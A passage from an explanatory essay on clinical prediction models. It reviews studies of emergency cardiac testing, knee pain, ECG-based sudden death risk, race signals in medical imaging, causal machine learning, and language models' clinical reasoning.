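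Patients had one of these tests after 3% of visits, and 14.6% of those tested later had a stent or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if either treatment followed, and trained a model to predict which tests would be positive. Its 16,405 inputs included the symptom recorded at triage and two years of earlier diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. Some of these are care-process signals, but the model had no information from after triage, so it couldn't use a troponin order from the same visit as a clue to what the doctor suspected.

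The model's predictions can be checked against the results for patients who had the test. Among tested patients whom the researchers had kept out of training, 1% of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk and 55% in the tenth with the highest. The researchers then estimated the cost of testing per year of life saved, using the benefits of treatment found in earlier trials. The average was $89,714, which looks reasonable by American standards, but the cost was $1,352,466 in the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. If the hospital had refused to pay more than $150,000 per year of life saved, it would have dropped 62% of its tests.

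### Patients with no test result

Under-testing is harder to prove. Doctors did not test most of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, so those patients have no test result to compare with the prediction. The doctors also had information that the model lacked, such as how the patient looked and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

Without the ECG, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same sample. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the ECG for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors evidently had good reasons for skipping many of these tests. A study that counted every disagreement with the model as a doctor's mistake would have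 greatly overstated how often doctors were wrong.

The researchers instead looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. A missed blockage often leads to a later diagnosis of heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Under widely used clinical rules, physicians should consider a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. In the two highest-risk groups, which made up 0.9% of untested patients, the rate was 8.3%. The true rates were probably higher, because non-fatal events counted only if the patient returned to the same health system.

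The doctors might have recognised the danger and decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. The study had already excluded people aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer or dementia. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked at patients who had no ECG, in effect using a recognition proxy in reverse. Doctors order an ECG for almost anyone they suspect of having heart trouble, even if they don't intend to operate, so they probably did not suspect it in patients without one. In the highest-risk quarter, 27.4% of patients had no ECG, and 4.3% of these had a serious event within 30 days. That is lower than the 7.5% for the whole quarter, which suggests that doctors chose fairly well who should get an ECG, but it is still more than twice the clinical threshold.

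### Shifts that test more or less

A high rate of later heart problems doesn't prove that testing would have prevented them. For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that some triage shifts lead to more testing than others. One nurse might tell the doctor that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another might assume the weather is the cause. Patients have little control over which team they meet, so those who arrive at the same hour of the same weekday should be similar on high-testing and low-testing shifts. Their recorded characteristics were nearly the same.

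The analysis fits an equation of this form:

A = β₀ + β₁T + β₂m + β₃(T × m) + time controls + error

Here A is 1 if the patient later died or had a heart problem, T is the testing rate among the other patients on the shift, and m is the patient's predicted risk. A negative β₃ means a high-testing shift does more good for patients at higher predicted risk.

Without the β₃ term, high-testing shifts had no detectable effect on health on average. When the term was included, its estimate was negative and statistically significant for both deaths and diagnosed heart problems, so more testing seemed to help high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the highest-testing quarter of shifts would lower their one-year death rate by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%.

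That estimate looks too large. Doctors tested 5.8% of high-risk patients on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts and 32.3% on the highest, so the change would add tests for at most 26.5% of the group. If those patients had the group's average risk and testing prevented all their deaths, the death rate would fall by only 2.0 points (0.265 × 7.7%). The estimate may be larger because the extra tests went to patients at unusually high risk, or because the high-testing teams were also better at noticing other problems. The experiment is good evidence that testing more high-risk patients would help, but weak evidence of how much.

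The researchers repeated the first parts of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients with Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. They classed 52.6% of tests as wasteful and estimated that the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't was at least 17.9% of the number tested. The insurance claims included neither ECGs nor shift times, so the researchers couldn't tell from them whether doctors had recognised the risk.

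### What the doctors seemed to get wrong

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared linear models with different numbers of inputs. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test had 49 inputs, while the one that best predicted the test results had 224. The extra inputs helped predict the results but not the doctors' decisions, so doctors had missed many weak clues in the patient's history rather than a single striking sign.

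Doctors weighted most of the 49 inputs sensibly, but chest pain was a clear exception. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. Doctors generally gave too much weight to symptoms, especially those typical of a heart attack, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers say these findings are only suggestive. A doctor who responds correctly to how a patient describes the pain will look biased to anyone who sees only "chest pain" in the triage record.

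Here the doctors' implicit formula was too simple, whereas older work on clinical versus statistical prediction held that people's reasoning is too complicated and that a simple formula would do better. The findings may differ because modern programs can combine hundreds of weak predictors without overfitting to chance patterns, which neither a clinician nor an early formula could do.

Payment for each test can explain why doctors test too many people, but it can't easily explain why they also miss those at high risk. On low-testing shifts, doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, but they also tested far fewer of the highest-risk patients, so a hospital that simply discouraged testing would probably miss more blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer prefer a policy that hardly changes the total number of tests but gives most of them to different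 patients.

### Pain that X-ray grades did not explain

A model can also find something new if researchers don't train it on physicians' opinions. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on a five-point scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British patients. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the scale misses.

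In 2021 a team led by Emma Pierson tried to tell these explanations apart. They trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

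| Pain gap between groups | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

A knee X-ray can carry information about a patient's weight, age or race as well as damage to the knee. A network that had learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them would shrink the racial gap without finding any damage. Predicting pain from the image is therefore not enough to support the conclusion, in National Academies slides about the study, that the pain is in the knee and "not in the head".

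Several checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. Its score remained a strong predictor after the team adjusted for weight, age, sex and recruitment site. The team also trained a version on no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. That version still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. They could have done better because they learned kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly because they recognised race, and this comparison can't separate the two.

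The network seems to detect something that radiologists don't score. Nineteen standard features of the X-ray accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions, and adjusting for them didn't weaken the link between its predictions and pain. Nobody has identified what accounts for the rest. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a knee replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The team called this analysis speculative. If the network has found real damage in the joint, surgery could relieve the pain, but only a study of patients who have the surgery could show whether it does.

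### A new sign in the electrocardiogram

The knee network's output did not identify the signal it had found. Obermeyer later led a team that tried to solve this problem for sudden cardiac death, which kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the lethal heart rhythms, but doctors struggle to predict who will need one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The usual ECG measurements are of limited help. In *Performance of the 12-lead ECG in predicting short- and long-term risk*, a study of 17,625 heart patients, these ECG measurements predicted sudden death with an AUROC of 0.68, which fell to about 0.6 when the researchers balanced the groups on other risk factors.

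The team published its results in *Nature* in June 2026. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the team trained a neural network on more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 Swedish patients, matched to death certificates. The network put 2.2% of patients in a high-risk group, where the annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 7%. The rate was 4.6% among patients whom the ultrasound measurement put at high risk, a group that included fewer than 14% of the network's high-risk patients. The signal also predicted risk in data from the United States and Taiwan.

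The comparison with ultrasound may overstate the network's advantage. If some patients with poor ultrasound results already had defibrillators, the devices would have prevented some deaths and lowered that group's death rate. Even so, 7% a year is a high risk, and the usual test had not flagged most of the patients the network identified.

To find out what the network had detected, the team trained a second network to alter a real low-risk ECG step by step until the first network rated it high-risk. Cardiologists already knew many of the features that appeared. One was new, a slight slurring in lead aVL, one of the standard views of the heart's electrical activity. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the slurring occurs at the end of the R wave, the tall spike in each heartbeat. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring, which could break up the electrical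 signal and produce the slurring.

That explanation fits other evidence that an ECG contains information about the heart's structure. In *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes*, Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress the ECGs of 41,927 British volunteers into 32 numbers, and found strong associations between those numbers and MRI measurements of the heart. But Obermeyer told Scientific American that the link to scarring in his study was preliminary and that nobody had confirmed it with biopsies. Altered ECGs show which features change the network's score, but those features don't necessarily reflect the cause of death.

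The advantage of a visible sign over a score is that cardiologists can study it without the network. They could measure the slurring by hand in new patients and check whether those with it die more often. In 2024 the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a general method of this kind, in which a model finds a pattern and people name it, then test the named idea on fresh data.

Software can also help name the signals. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two large sets of X-rays, proposes differences in words, and ranks them by how well they separate the sets. Its top suggestion matched the known difference in 47% of 57 test cases, but in only 23% of the hardest ones. When the system compared pneumonia patients who died with those who survived, it reported more fluid and inflammation in the lungs of those who died, and more tubes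 and catheters. A physician has to recognise that the tubes and catheters are a care-process signal.

### Race in medical images

Some real signals give doctors no obvious way to help a patient. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and still did well on images from hospitals not included in their training data. The researchers treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, which makes the result more puzzling.

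They tested the obvious explanations by checking how well each could predict race.

| Information available to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The signal was also hard to locate. Networks could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole image, so a developer couldn't remove the signal by covering part of the picture, as one might with a metal marker. Networks still succeeded on images that the researchers had filtered until radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays.

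These tests don't rule out every ordinary explanation. Removing the brightest areas may have left some bone behind, and many weak clues could add up to a strong one. When the researchers trained a network on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the list of diagnoses suggests, or balancing the groups may have left the network with too little data.

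Later studies have partly explained how models recognize race from X-rays. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), technical settings, such as the direction from which staff take the X-ray, contribute substantially. Shen and colleagues likewise concluded that the differences between racial groups came from how staff had taken the images rather than from anatomy, but their system often misses subtle differences, so it can't rule out anatomical ones.

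*An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024) found that a network could recognise race from a single heart MRI image. Its heat maps highlighted image artefacts about half the time. The researchers traced one misleading association to chance, because the White volunteers they had randomly selected had been scanned earlier, when the procedure may have been slightly different. They thought that real differences in the heart might account for some of the remaining signal.

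Identifying a visible difference doesn't establish its cause either. For *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), an expert panel examined altered chest X-rays to see what made a network more likely to predict that a patient was Black. One feature was a smaller upper lung area. The panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume and suspected that the smaller area reflected which patients had their X-rays taken from the front rather than the back. The panel also warned against treating apparent differences in bone density as biological, since the environment or the imaging process could produce them.

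The main worry is that a diagnostic model might use race as a shortcut, leading to worse care for some patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on patients whom a model wrongly labels healthy, because they may not get the treatment they need. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that chest X-ray models make this mistake more often for Black patients and women. MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This correlation doesn't prove that recognising race caused the gaps. Some of the gaps also tend to disappear when researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

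*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found that none had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either of two hospitals. But at a shared alarm threshold, the share of healthy patients flagged as ill differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. This can happen if a model gives everyone in one group slightly higher scores, which leaves that group's AUROC unchanged but pushes more of its healthy members over the threshold. The study could also have missed modest differences in AUROC, since at the first hospital a gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

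### Whether a signal needs a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain, so it would be odd to reject an accurate model only because nobody understands it. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A convincing explanation of how a treatment works can also be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs increased the death rate.

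Critics reply that clinical trials are why doctors trust drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. A trial measures the effect of giving the drug, while a high AUROC on past records shows only that a model predicts well under existing care, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia data.

This reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't show that a mechanism is necessary. A hospital could test an unexplained score in a cluster-randomised trial. If the score helped patients, it would have passed the same kind of test as aspirin.

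Knowing the mechanism would still help doctors judge where the result applies. Aspirin acts on the same enzymes in every hospital, whereas test orders depend on local habits that a manager can change quickly. If biopsies confirm that scarring causes the slurred ECG, cardiologists will have a reason to expect the sign to work in other countries, and will know to look for patients in whom something else causes it. Success in new hospitals doesn't by itself show that a signal reflects disease, since models' ability to recognize patients' race also transfers well.

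How much evidence doctors need depends on what they plan to do with the signal. Obermeyer suggests using the network's score to choose patients for established tests, rather than as a reason to implant a defibrillator. A false alarm would then usually lead to an unnecessary ultrasound scan rather than unnecessary surgery. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American much more research was needed before doctors used such findings to select people for defibrillators.

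## Experiments with causal models and with language models

If knowing a signal's mechanism helps doctors judge where the signal will hold, developers could try to build that knowledge into models. Some have written down which diseases cause which symptoms and programmed a computer to reason from that information. Others have trained ordinary models only on inputs that cause the outcome. Language models might also pick up causal knowledge, because the text they learn to predict includes many medical explanations.

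### Ranking diseases by what a cure would change

Diagnostic programs usually rank diseases by how likely the patient is to have them. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that doctors want to know which disease is causing the symptoms. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. The patient may well have emphysema, a lung disease common in smokers, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart, would explain them.

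Suppose that of 10,000 elderly smokers, 4,000 have emphysema and 500 have angina, independently of each other. Angina causes chest pain in 80% of those who have it, emphysema causes none, and other causes produce it in 10% of the whole group. In total, 1,360 people have chest pain, of whom 544 (40%) have emphysema and 410 (30%) have angina. A program that ranks diagnoses by probability puts emphysema first.

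A counterfactual ranking orders diseases by the chance that a patient's pain would go away if a doctor could cure that disease and change nothing else. Curing emphysema would relieve none of the 1,360 patients, while curing angina would relieve 360 (26%), so angina now ranks first. The other 50 patients with angina would still have pain from another cause.

For a patient with several symptoms, Richens and colleagues add up these probabilities:

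expected disablement = Σ P(symptom would vanish if the disease were cured | the patient's findings)

They also tested "expected sufficiency", the number of symptoms that would remain if every cause except the disease in question were removed. In the example it is 400/1,360, or 29%, because it includes 40 people whose pain has two causes. The two measures performed almost identically.

Medical records alone can't supply these numbers, because nobody observes the same patient with and without the disease, so Richens and colleagues had to assume how causes combine. In their model, as in the example, each disease independently triggers a symptom or fails to, and the symptom appears if at least one disease triggers it.

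### The comparison with doctors

Richens and colleagues tested both rankings on 1,671 vignettes, short invented cases that doctors write to represent a typical patient with a given disease. Forty-four other doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the vignettes and could list several possible diseases for each. For each case, the program gave a list of the same length as the doctor's, and an answer counted as correct if it included the true disease.

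The doctors' average accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 72.5% for the probability ranking and 77.3% for the counterfactual ranking. The counterfactual ranking was at least as accurate as 33 of the 44 doctors, though the difference was statistically significant for only 20 of them. It placed the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in 24.7% of vignettes and lower in 1.9%. The gain was small for the top-ranked disease and larger further down the list, where doctors look for alternatives worth testing.

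Both rankings used the same disease model, so the improvement must come from the change of question. Doctors and epidemiologists had supplied that model, including which diseases cause which symptoms and how often. The program therefore reasoned well from causal knowledge that people had given it, but the study doesn't show that a program could learn such knowledge from hospital records.

The vignettes may also have favoured the counterfactual method. The writers started from a disease and described its effects on a patient, so the right answer was always a disease that explained the symptoms. Real patients have unrelated complaints and incomplete histories. But the doctors could read free-text notes that the program couldn't use. In *Author Correction*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) disclosed that all three worked for Babylon Health, which the original article had listed as an affiliation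 but not as a competing interest.

The paper cites the pneumonia patients with asthma as a reason to use causal methods, but a better diagnostic ranking wouldn't have helped them. Their doctors already knew the diagnosis and needed to know the risk of treating them at home.

### Why causal inputs should transfer

Suppose Hospital A's records had a column for severity of illness. A model that used only severity would have an AUROC of about 0.80 in both Hospital A and Hospital B, because severe illness kills 20% of patients in both. The AUROC of the model that used the number of tests fell from 0.71 in Hospital A to 0.5 in Hospital B.

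Theorists have generalised this. If a model's inputs include every direct cause of an outcome, and those causes go on producing it in the same way, then the probability of the outcome given its causes stays the same however much everything else changes. Under these assumptions, the weights θ that describe the causal mechanism are also the ones that minimise

max over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here f_θ(X) is the prediction from the inputs X, E_Q is the average in setting Q, and Q ranges over every setting in which someone has changed the inputs by any amount but not the mechanism that produces Y. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so a model that does worse in that case can still predict better in every hospital that a developer is likely to encounter.

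### Sixteen tasks in which causal inputs did not help

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests the idea on 16 prediction tasks, about half of them medical, in which researchers could train a model on one group of people and test it on another. For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research and, for intensive care, advice from a medical practitioner.

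For diabetes, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes leads to them.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate, within statistical error, on both the original group and the new one. They also lost no more accuracy on the new group than models restricted to causes did. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy on the new group. Models trained with methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the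 causal or arguably causal inputs.

In the data on hospital deaths, only five of the 7,491 inputs counted as causes: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. No physician would predict who will die in intensive care from those alone. Physicians look at blood pressure, breathing and laboratory results, many of which are effects of the illness. Diagnosis generally means inferring causes from effects, so a model restricted to causes is further from a physician's reasoning than one that can use everything. The looser "arguably causal" set had 1,445 inputs, including the vital signs that doctors routinely check, but it didn't beat the full set either.

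The shift between patient groups was also mild in the way that matters most for test orders. In the hospital-death task, the new group was patients insured by Medicare, in the same database from a single Boston hospital, and a change of insurance need not change what a lactate order indicates about a patient. The study is strong evidence against assuming that causal inputs transfer better, but only weak evidence about what happens when ordering habits change.

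Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical cases in which causal methods might help. One is predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. The other comes from Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on Boston records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but held up well if the researchers first grouped different entries for the same bodily measurement into one clinical concept. Grouping probably worked because it removed a recording artefact, the name under which the system stored a value. It required medical knowledge, but not necessarily knowledge of what causes death.

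### The replies

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the 16 tasks, which concerned income, public health insurance and voting. The relationships between many supposedly causal inputs and the outcome changed a lot between groups, while those for many non-causal inputs hardly changed. A true and complete causal mechanism should be stable, so they suspect that some inputs were mislabelled or some confounders were not recorded. If the non-causal signals were stable, that would explain why using them helped.

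They illustrated the point with artificial data:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is a cause of y, r is a set of non-causal inputs, and s is the strength of the link between r and y. In training, s was 1. The model that used all the inputs did better than the model that used only x when s stayed at 1, but worse when s flipped to −1.

If x and r are independent and average zero, the formula also implies that the full model's average squared error in the new setting is (1 − s)²V plus the noise, where V is the variance that the non-causal inputs explained in training. The causal model's error is s²V plus the noise. The full model is therefore better as long as s is above 0.5, so a developer gains from discarding a non-causal signal only if it loses more than half its strength. In Hospital B, the link between orders and severity disappeared altogether, so the loss was well above that threshold.

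*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for developers who have a few labelled patients from the new setting. Its example is a skin cancer model that is moved between populations with different skin tones. The developer knows that one symptom will look different but isn't sure about another. One candidate model uses only the causes of the cancer, and a second adds the uncertain symptom.

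Kostin and colleagues prove that a developer with M candidates and n new patients can reliably exploit the best candidate if its average error is lower than the others' by an amount of the order of log(M)/n. This assumes plenty of data from the old setting and limits on how far the inputs have shifted. If the gap is smaller, no method can reliably do so. With ten times as many patients, the developer can exploit a gap one-tenth the size. The gaps tend to be large when the settings differ greatly, so causal knowledge is most useful then. These proofs cover linear regression, and a hospital's real data will be messier.

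Other critics blame the standard tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular datasets don't contain the harmful changes in misleading signals that they are supposed to measure. In *Aggregation hides out-of-distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that the overall average hid groups of examples, sometimes more than half of a test set, in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data.

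These replies explain the result but don't overturn it. The label "causal" turned out to be a poor guide to which inputs will be stable. A symptom can be a stable predictor because the disease produces it the same way everywhere, and a real cause can have a different effect where doctors treat it differently.

### Software that searches for causes

Nobody can confidently sort thousands of inputs by hand, so some developers use causal discovery algorithms, which are meant to infer from patterns of correlation which variables cause which. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the algorithms usually found no causes. One algorithm did find causes of unemployment, but they included the number of weeks the person had worked in the past year, which is better seen as a result of being unemployed.

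Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, tried three such algorithms on intensive care records from the same Boston hospital and gave the selected inputs to language models. The selections often made predictions worse and never consistently improved them. Wang and colleagues blame the algorithms' assumptions, including that of no unrecorded confounders. Hospital records badly violate that assumption because they don't directly show how ill a patient is or what the doctor suspects.

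Asking a language model to choose the causal inputs worked better. On the older of two sets of records, Gemini Pro's average AUROC over seven outcomes was 0.656 with the inputs it had chosen and 0.657 with all of them. The difference was probably small because the model hadn't been trained on these patients. It was already predicting from general medical knowledge, so removing inputs it would have ignored had little effect.

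### Language models as predictors of risk

REACT-LLM mainly compared 15 language models with six ordinary types of prediction model. The outcomes included death in hospital, sepsis, kidney injury and readmission within 30 days. Each language model read a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and measurements as text and gave a probability.

| Outcome | Best ordinary model | Best language model |
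|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.833 | 0.741 |
| Sepsis | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.523 |

*AUROC on the older set of records.*

The ordinary models outperformed the language models in almost every comparison. In predicting readmission, 13 of the 15 language models did worse than chance, possibly because 27% of the patients died in hospital and couldn't be readmitted. A program that assigns the sickest patients the highest chance of readmission will rank many of them too high, while a model trained on the records can learn the pattern without representing its cause.

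The comparison favored the ordinary models, which learned from 6,600 patients at the same hospital as the test patients. Their inputs included drugs and procedures, so they could pick up local habits. Wang and colleagues therefore show that general medical knowledge is a poor substitute for local data for estimating local risk. Their experiment doesn't show which kind of model would work better elsewhere.

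Extra training on medical text hasn't clearly made language models predict as well as ordinary models. Wang and colleagues cite ClinicalBench, a 2024 comparison in which both medical and general language models consistently did worse than ordinary models on three tasks. They also cite a study by Ben Shoham and Rappoport that further trained a language model to predict diagnoses and readmissions, and reported better results than earlier methods. That training makes the model more like an ordinary predictor, with the same opportunity to learn from care-process signals.

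### Questions about cause and effect

Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, tested causal reasoning more directly. They wrote 99 questions about eight common blood tests, a third of them on each level of a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: does a 68-year-old woman who smokes have a higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, than a 30-year-old who doesn't?
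- Intervention: what will happen to a 61-year-old woman's HbA1c of 8.2 in the seven months after she quits smoking?
- Counterfactual: would it still be 8.2 if she had never smoked?

Four medically trained raters judged the answers of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the much smaller Llama-3.2-8b. Overall, o1 did better, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.73 for Llama. Across both models, most raters accepted 60 of 66 answers about interventions, 54 of 66 about counterfactuals and 45 of 66 about associations.

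This order is odd because association is supposed to be the easiest level. Bhasuran and colleagues note that the intervention questions often concerned well-known clinical relationships, which may explain it. Medical texts often state that quitting smoking is good for the body, and a model can repeat this without any reasoning. The raters also had no real patient who had quit, so they could judge only whether an answer agreed with medical opinion. The study reports o1's specificity inconsistently, as 0.93 in the abstract and 0.70 in the detailed results.

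In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested language models for memorised answers. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinician confirmed that this was the only right choice in 68 of the altered questions. A model that can work out why each remaining option is wrong should still succeed, but one that relies on recognising a familiar answer will not find it among the options.

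All the models reported on made more mistakes after the change, but the size of the increase varied widely. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports 6 errors out of 68 for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Llama, though these may be the additional errors rather than the totals. The drop in accuracy is evidence that some earlier success came from recognition. However, people may also find "none of the others" harder to choose, and recognition alone does not easily explain DeepSeek's result.

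In April 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham published a test of newer models in the same journal. They gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. The models did consistently poorly at the earlier steps, such as listing the diseases worth testing for.

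| Study | Language models tested |
|---|---|
| Bhasuran and colleagues | o1, Llama-3.2-8b |
| Wang and colleagues | o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 (three sizes) |
| Bedi and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Mass General Brigham | 21 models, among them Grok 4, GPT-5, two versions of Gemini 3.0 (Pro and Flash) and Claude 4.5 Opus |

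Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores apply only to older ones. The tests are still useful because a higher score on the original exam questions would not show that a newer model had stopped relying on familiar answers.

### Why a fluent explanation proves little

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and the reasons often sound like a physician's. They generate these reasons as they generate any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Medical writing contains both the conclusion that smoking raises blood sugar and the standard explanation of why, so a model that has picked the conclusion for any reason can also produce that explanation.

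A model might read an emergency note that records a fever, low blood pressure and the fact that the doctor has sent blood cultures, then answer "sepsis" and cite only the fever and blood pressure. If deleting the sentence about the cultures changes the answer, the model was relying on the doctor's suspicion of infection, and its explanation left that out. The explanation may still be medically correct, so a reader can't detect the omission.

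Research on older models found something similar. GPT-3 could give answers that seemed to follow a hypothetical scenario but depended on simple cues in the wording, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of how language models reason. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that learning to predict the next word does not capture causal knowledge correctly. The researchers took their test questions from recent text and used a statistical check for whether the models had seen that text in training.

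Bhasuran and colleagues' raters also scored the models' explanations separately from their answers. Llama's explanations had a slightly higher AUROC than o1's (0.81 against 0.76), although its answers were worse. The difference is within the variation between raters, but there is no evidence here that the model with better explanations was also more accurate.

Physicians' explanations are also imperfect guides to their reasoning. In Schmidt and Boshuizen's pancreatitis study, experts' explanations only partly matched what they had said while diagnosing. But a physician who explains a mechanism has usually been tested on it and can be questioned about a new case, and colleagues have some experience of the mistakes such a physician makes.

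### Cases in which language models match physicians

The best evidence for language models is their diagnostic performance. Bhasuran and colleagues cite a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which an OpenAI model outperformed both senior and trainee physicians on five clinical reasoning tasks. The model was more accurate, gave clearer explanations and more often included dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The Mass General Brigham result, with over 90% of final diagnoses correct, also supports language models, although the paper emphasizes the failures.

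Such results are worth taking seriously even if the model does not reason as a physician does. In many of Meehl's comparisons, formulas beat clinicians without resembling clinical reasoning. If a language model reliably names the right disease in new patients, a hospital has a good reason to use it as a second opinion.

A written case is easier to diagnose than a patient because somebody has already decided which symptoms to mention, which tests to order and which results to include. Those decisions reflect what a physician suspected. If a vignette reports a troponin level, for example, the reader can infer that the heart is worth considering. This may partly explain why the models in the Mass General Brigham study did so well with the full case and so poorly when they had to propose the possible diagnoses themselves. A harder test would start with what is known when the patient arrives,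 before a physician has ordered anything, and make the model choose what to find out next.

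## How to check whether a signal reflects a clinical mechanism

Developers have to test a model's signal directly, because a fluent explanation doesn't show where the signal came from. The checks take anywhere from an afternoon to years, and it makes sense to start with the quick ones because they are sometimes enough to answer the question.

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates, every hour, each ward patient's risk of dying or having a cardiac arrest within two days. One of its inputs is the number of lactate tests the patient has had in the past 24 hours. Patients with three or more tests have a much higher risk than patients with none. There are at least three possible reasons:

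- Physiology: the patient's lactate is high, and staff repeat the test every few hours until it falls. The count then reflects how long the patient's tissues have been short of oxygen.
- Clinicians' judgment: doctors are worried about something that isn't in the record, such as grey skin, and keep testing to find out what is wrong.
- Artefact: the blood analyser on one ward reports lactate with every sample, whether or not anyone wanted it, and that ward takes the sickest patients.

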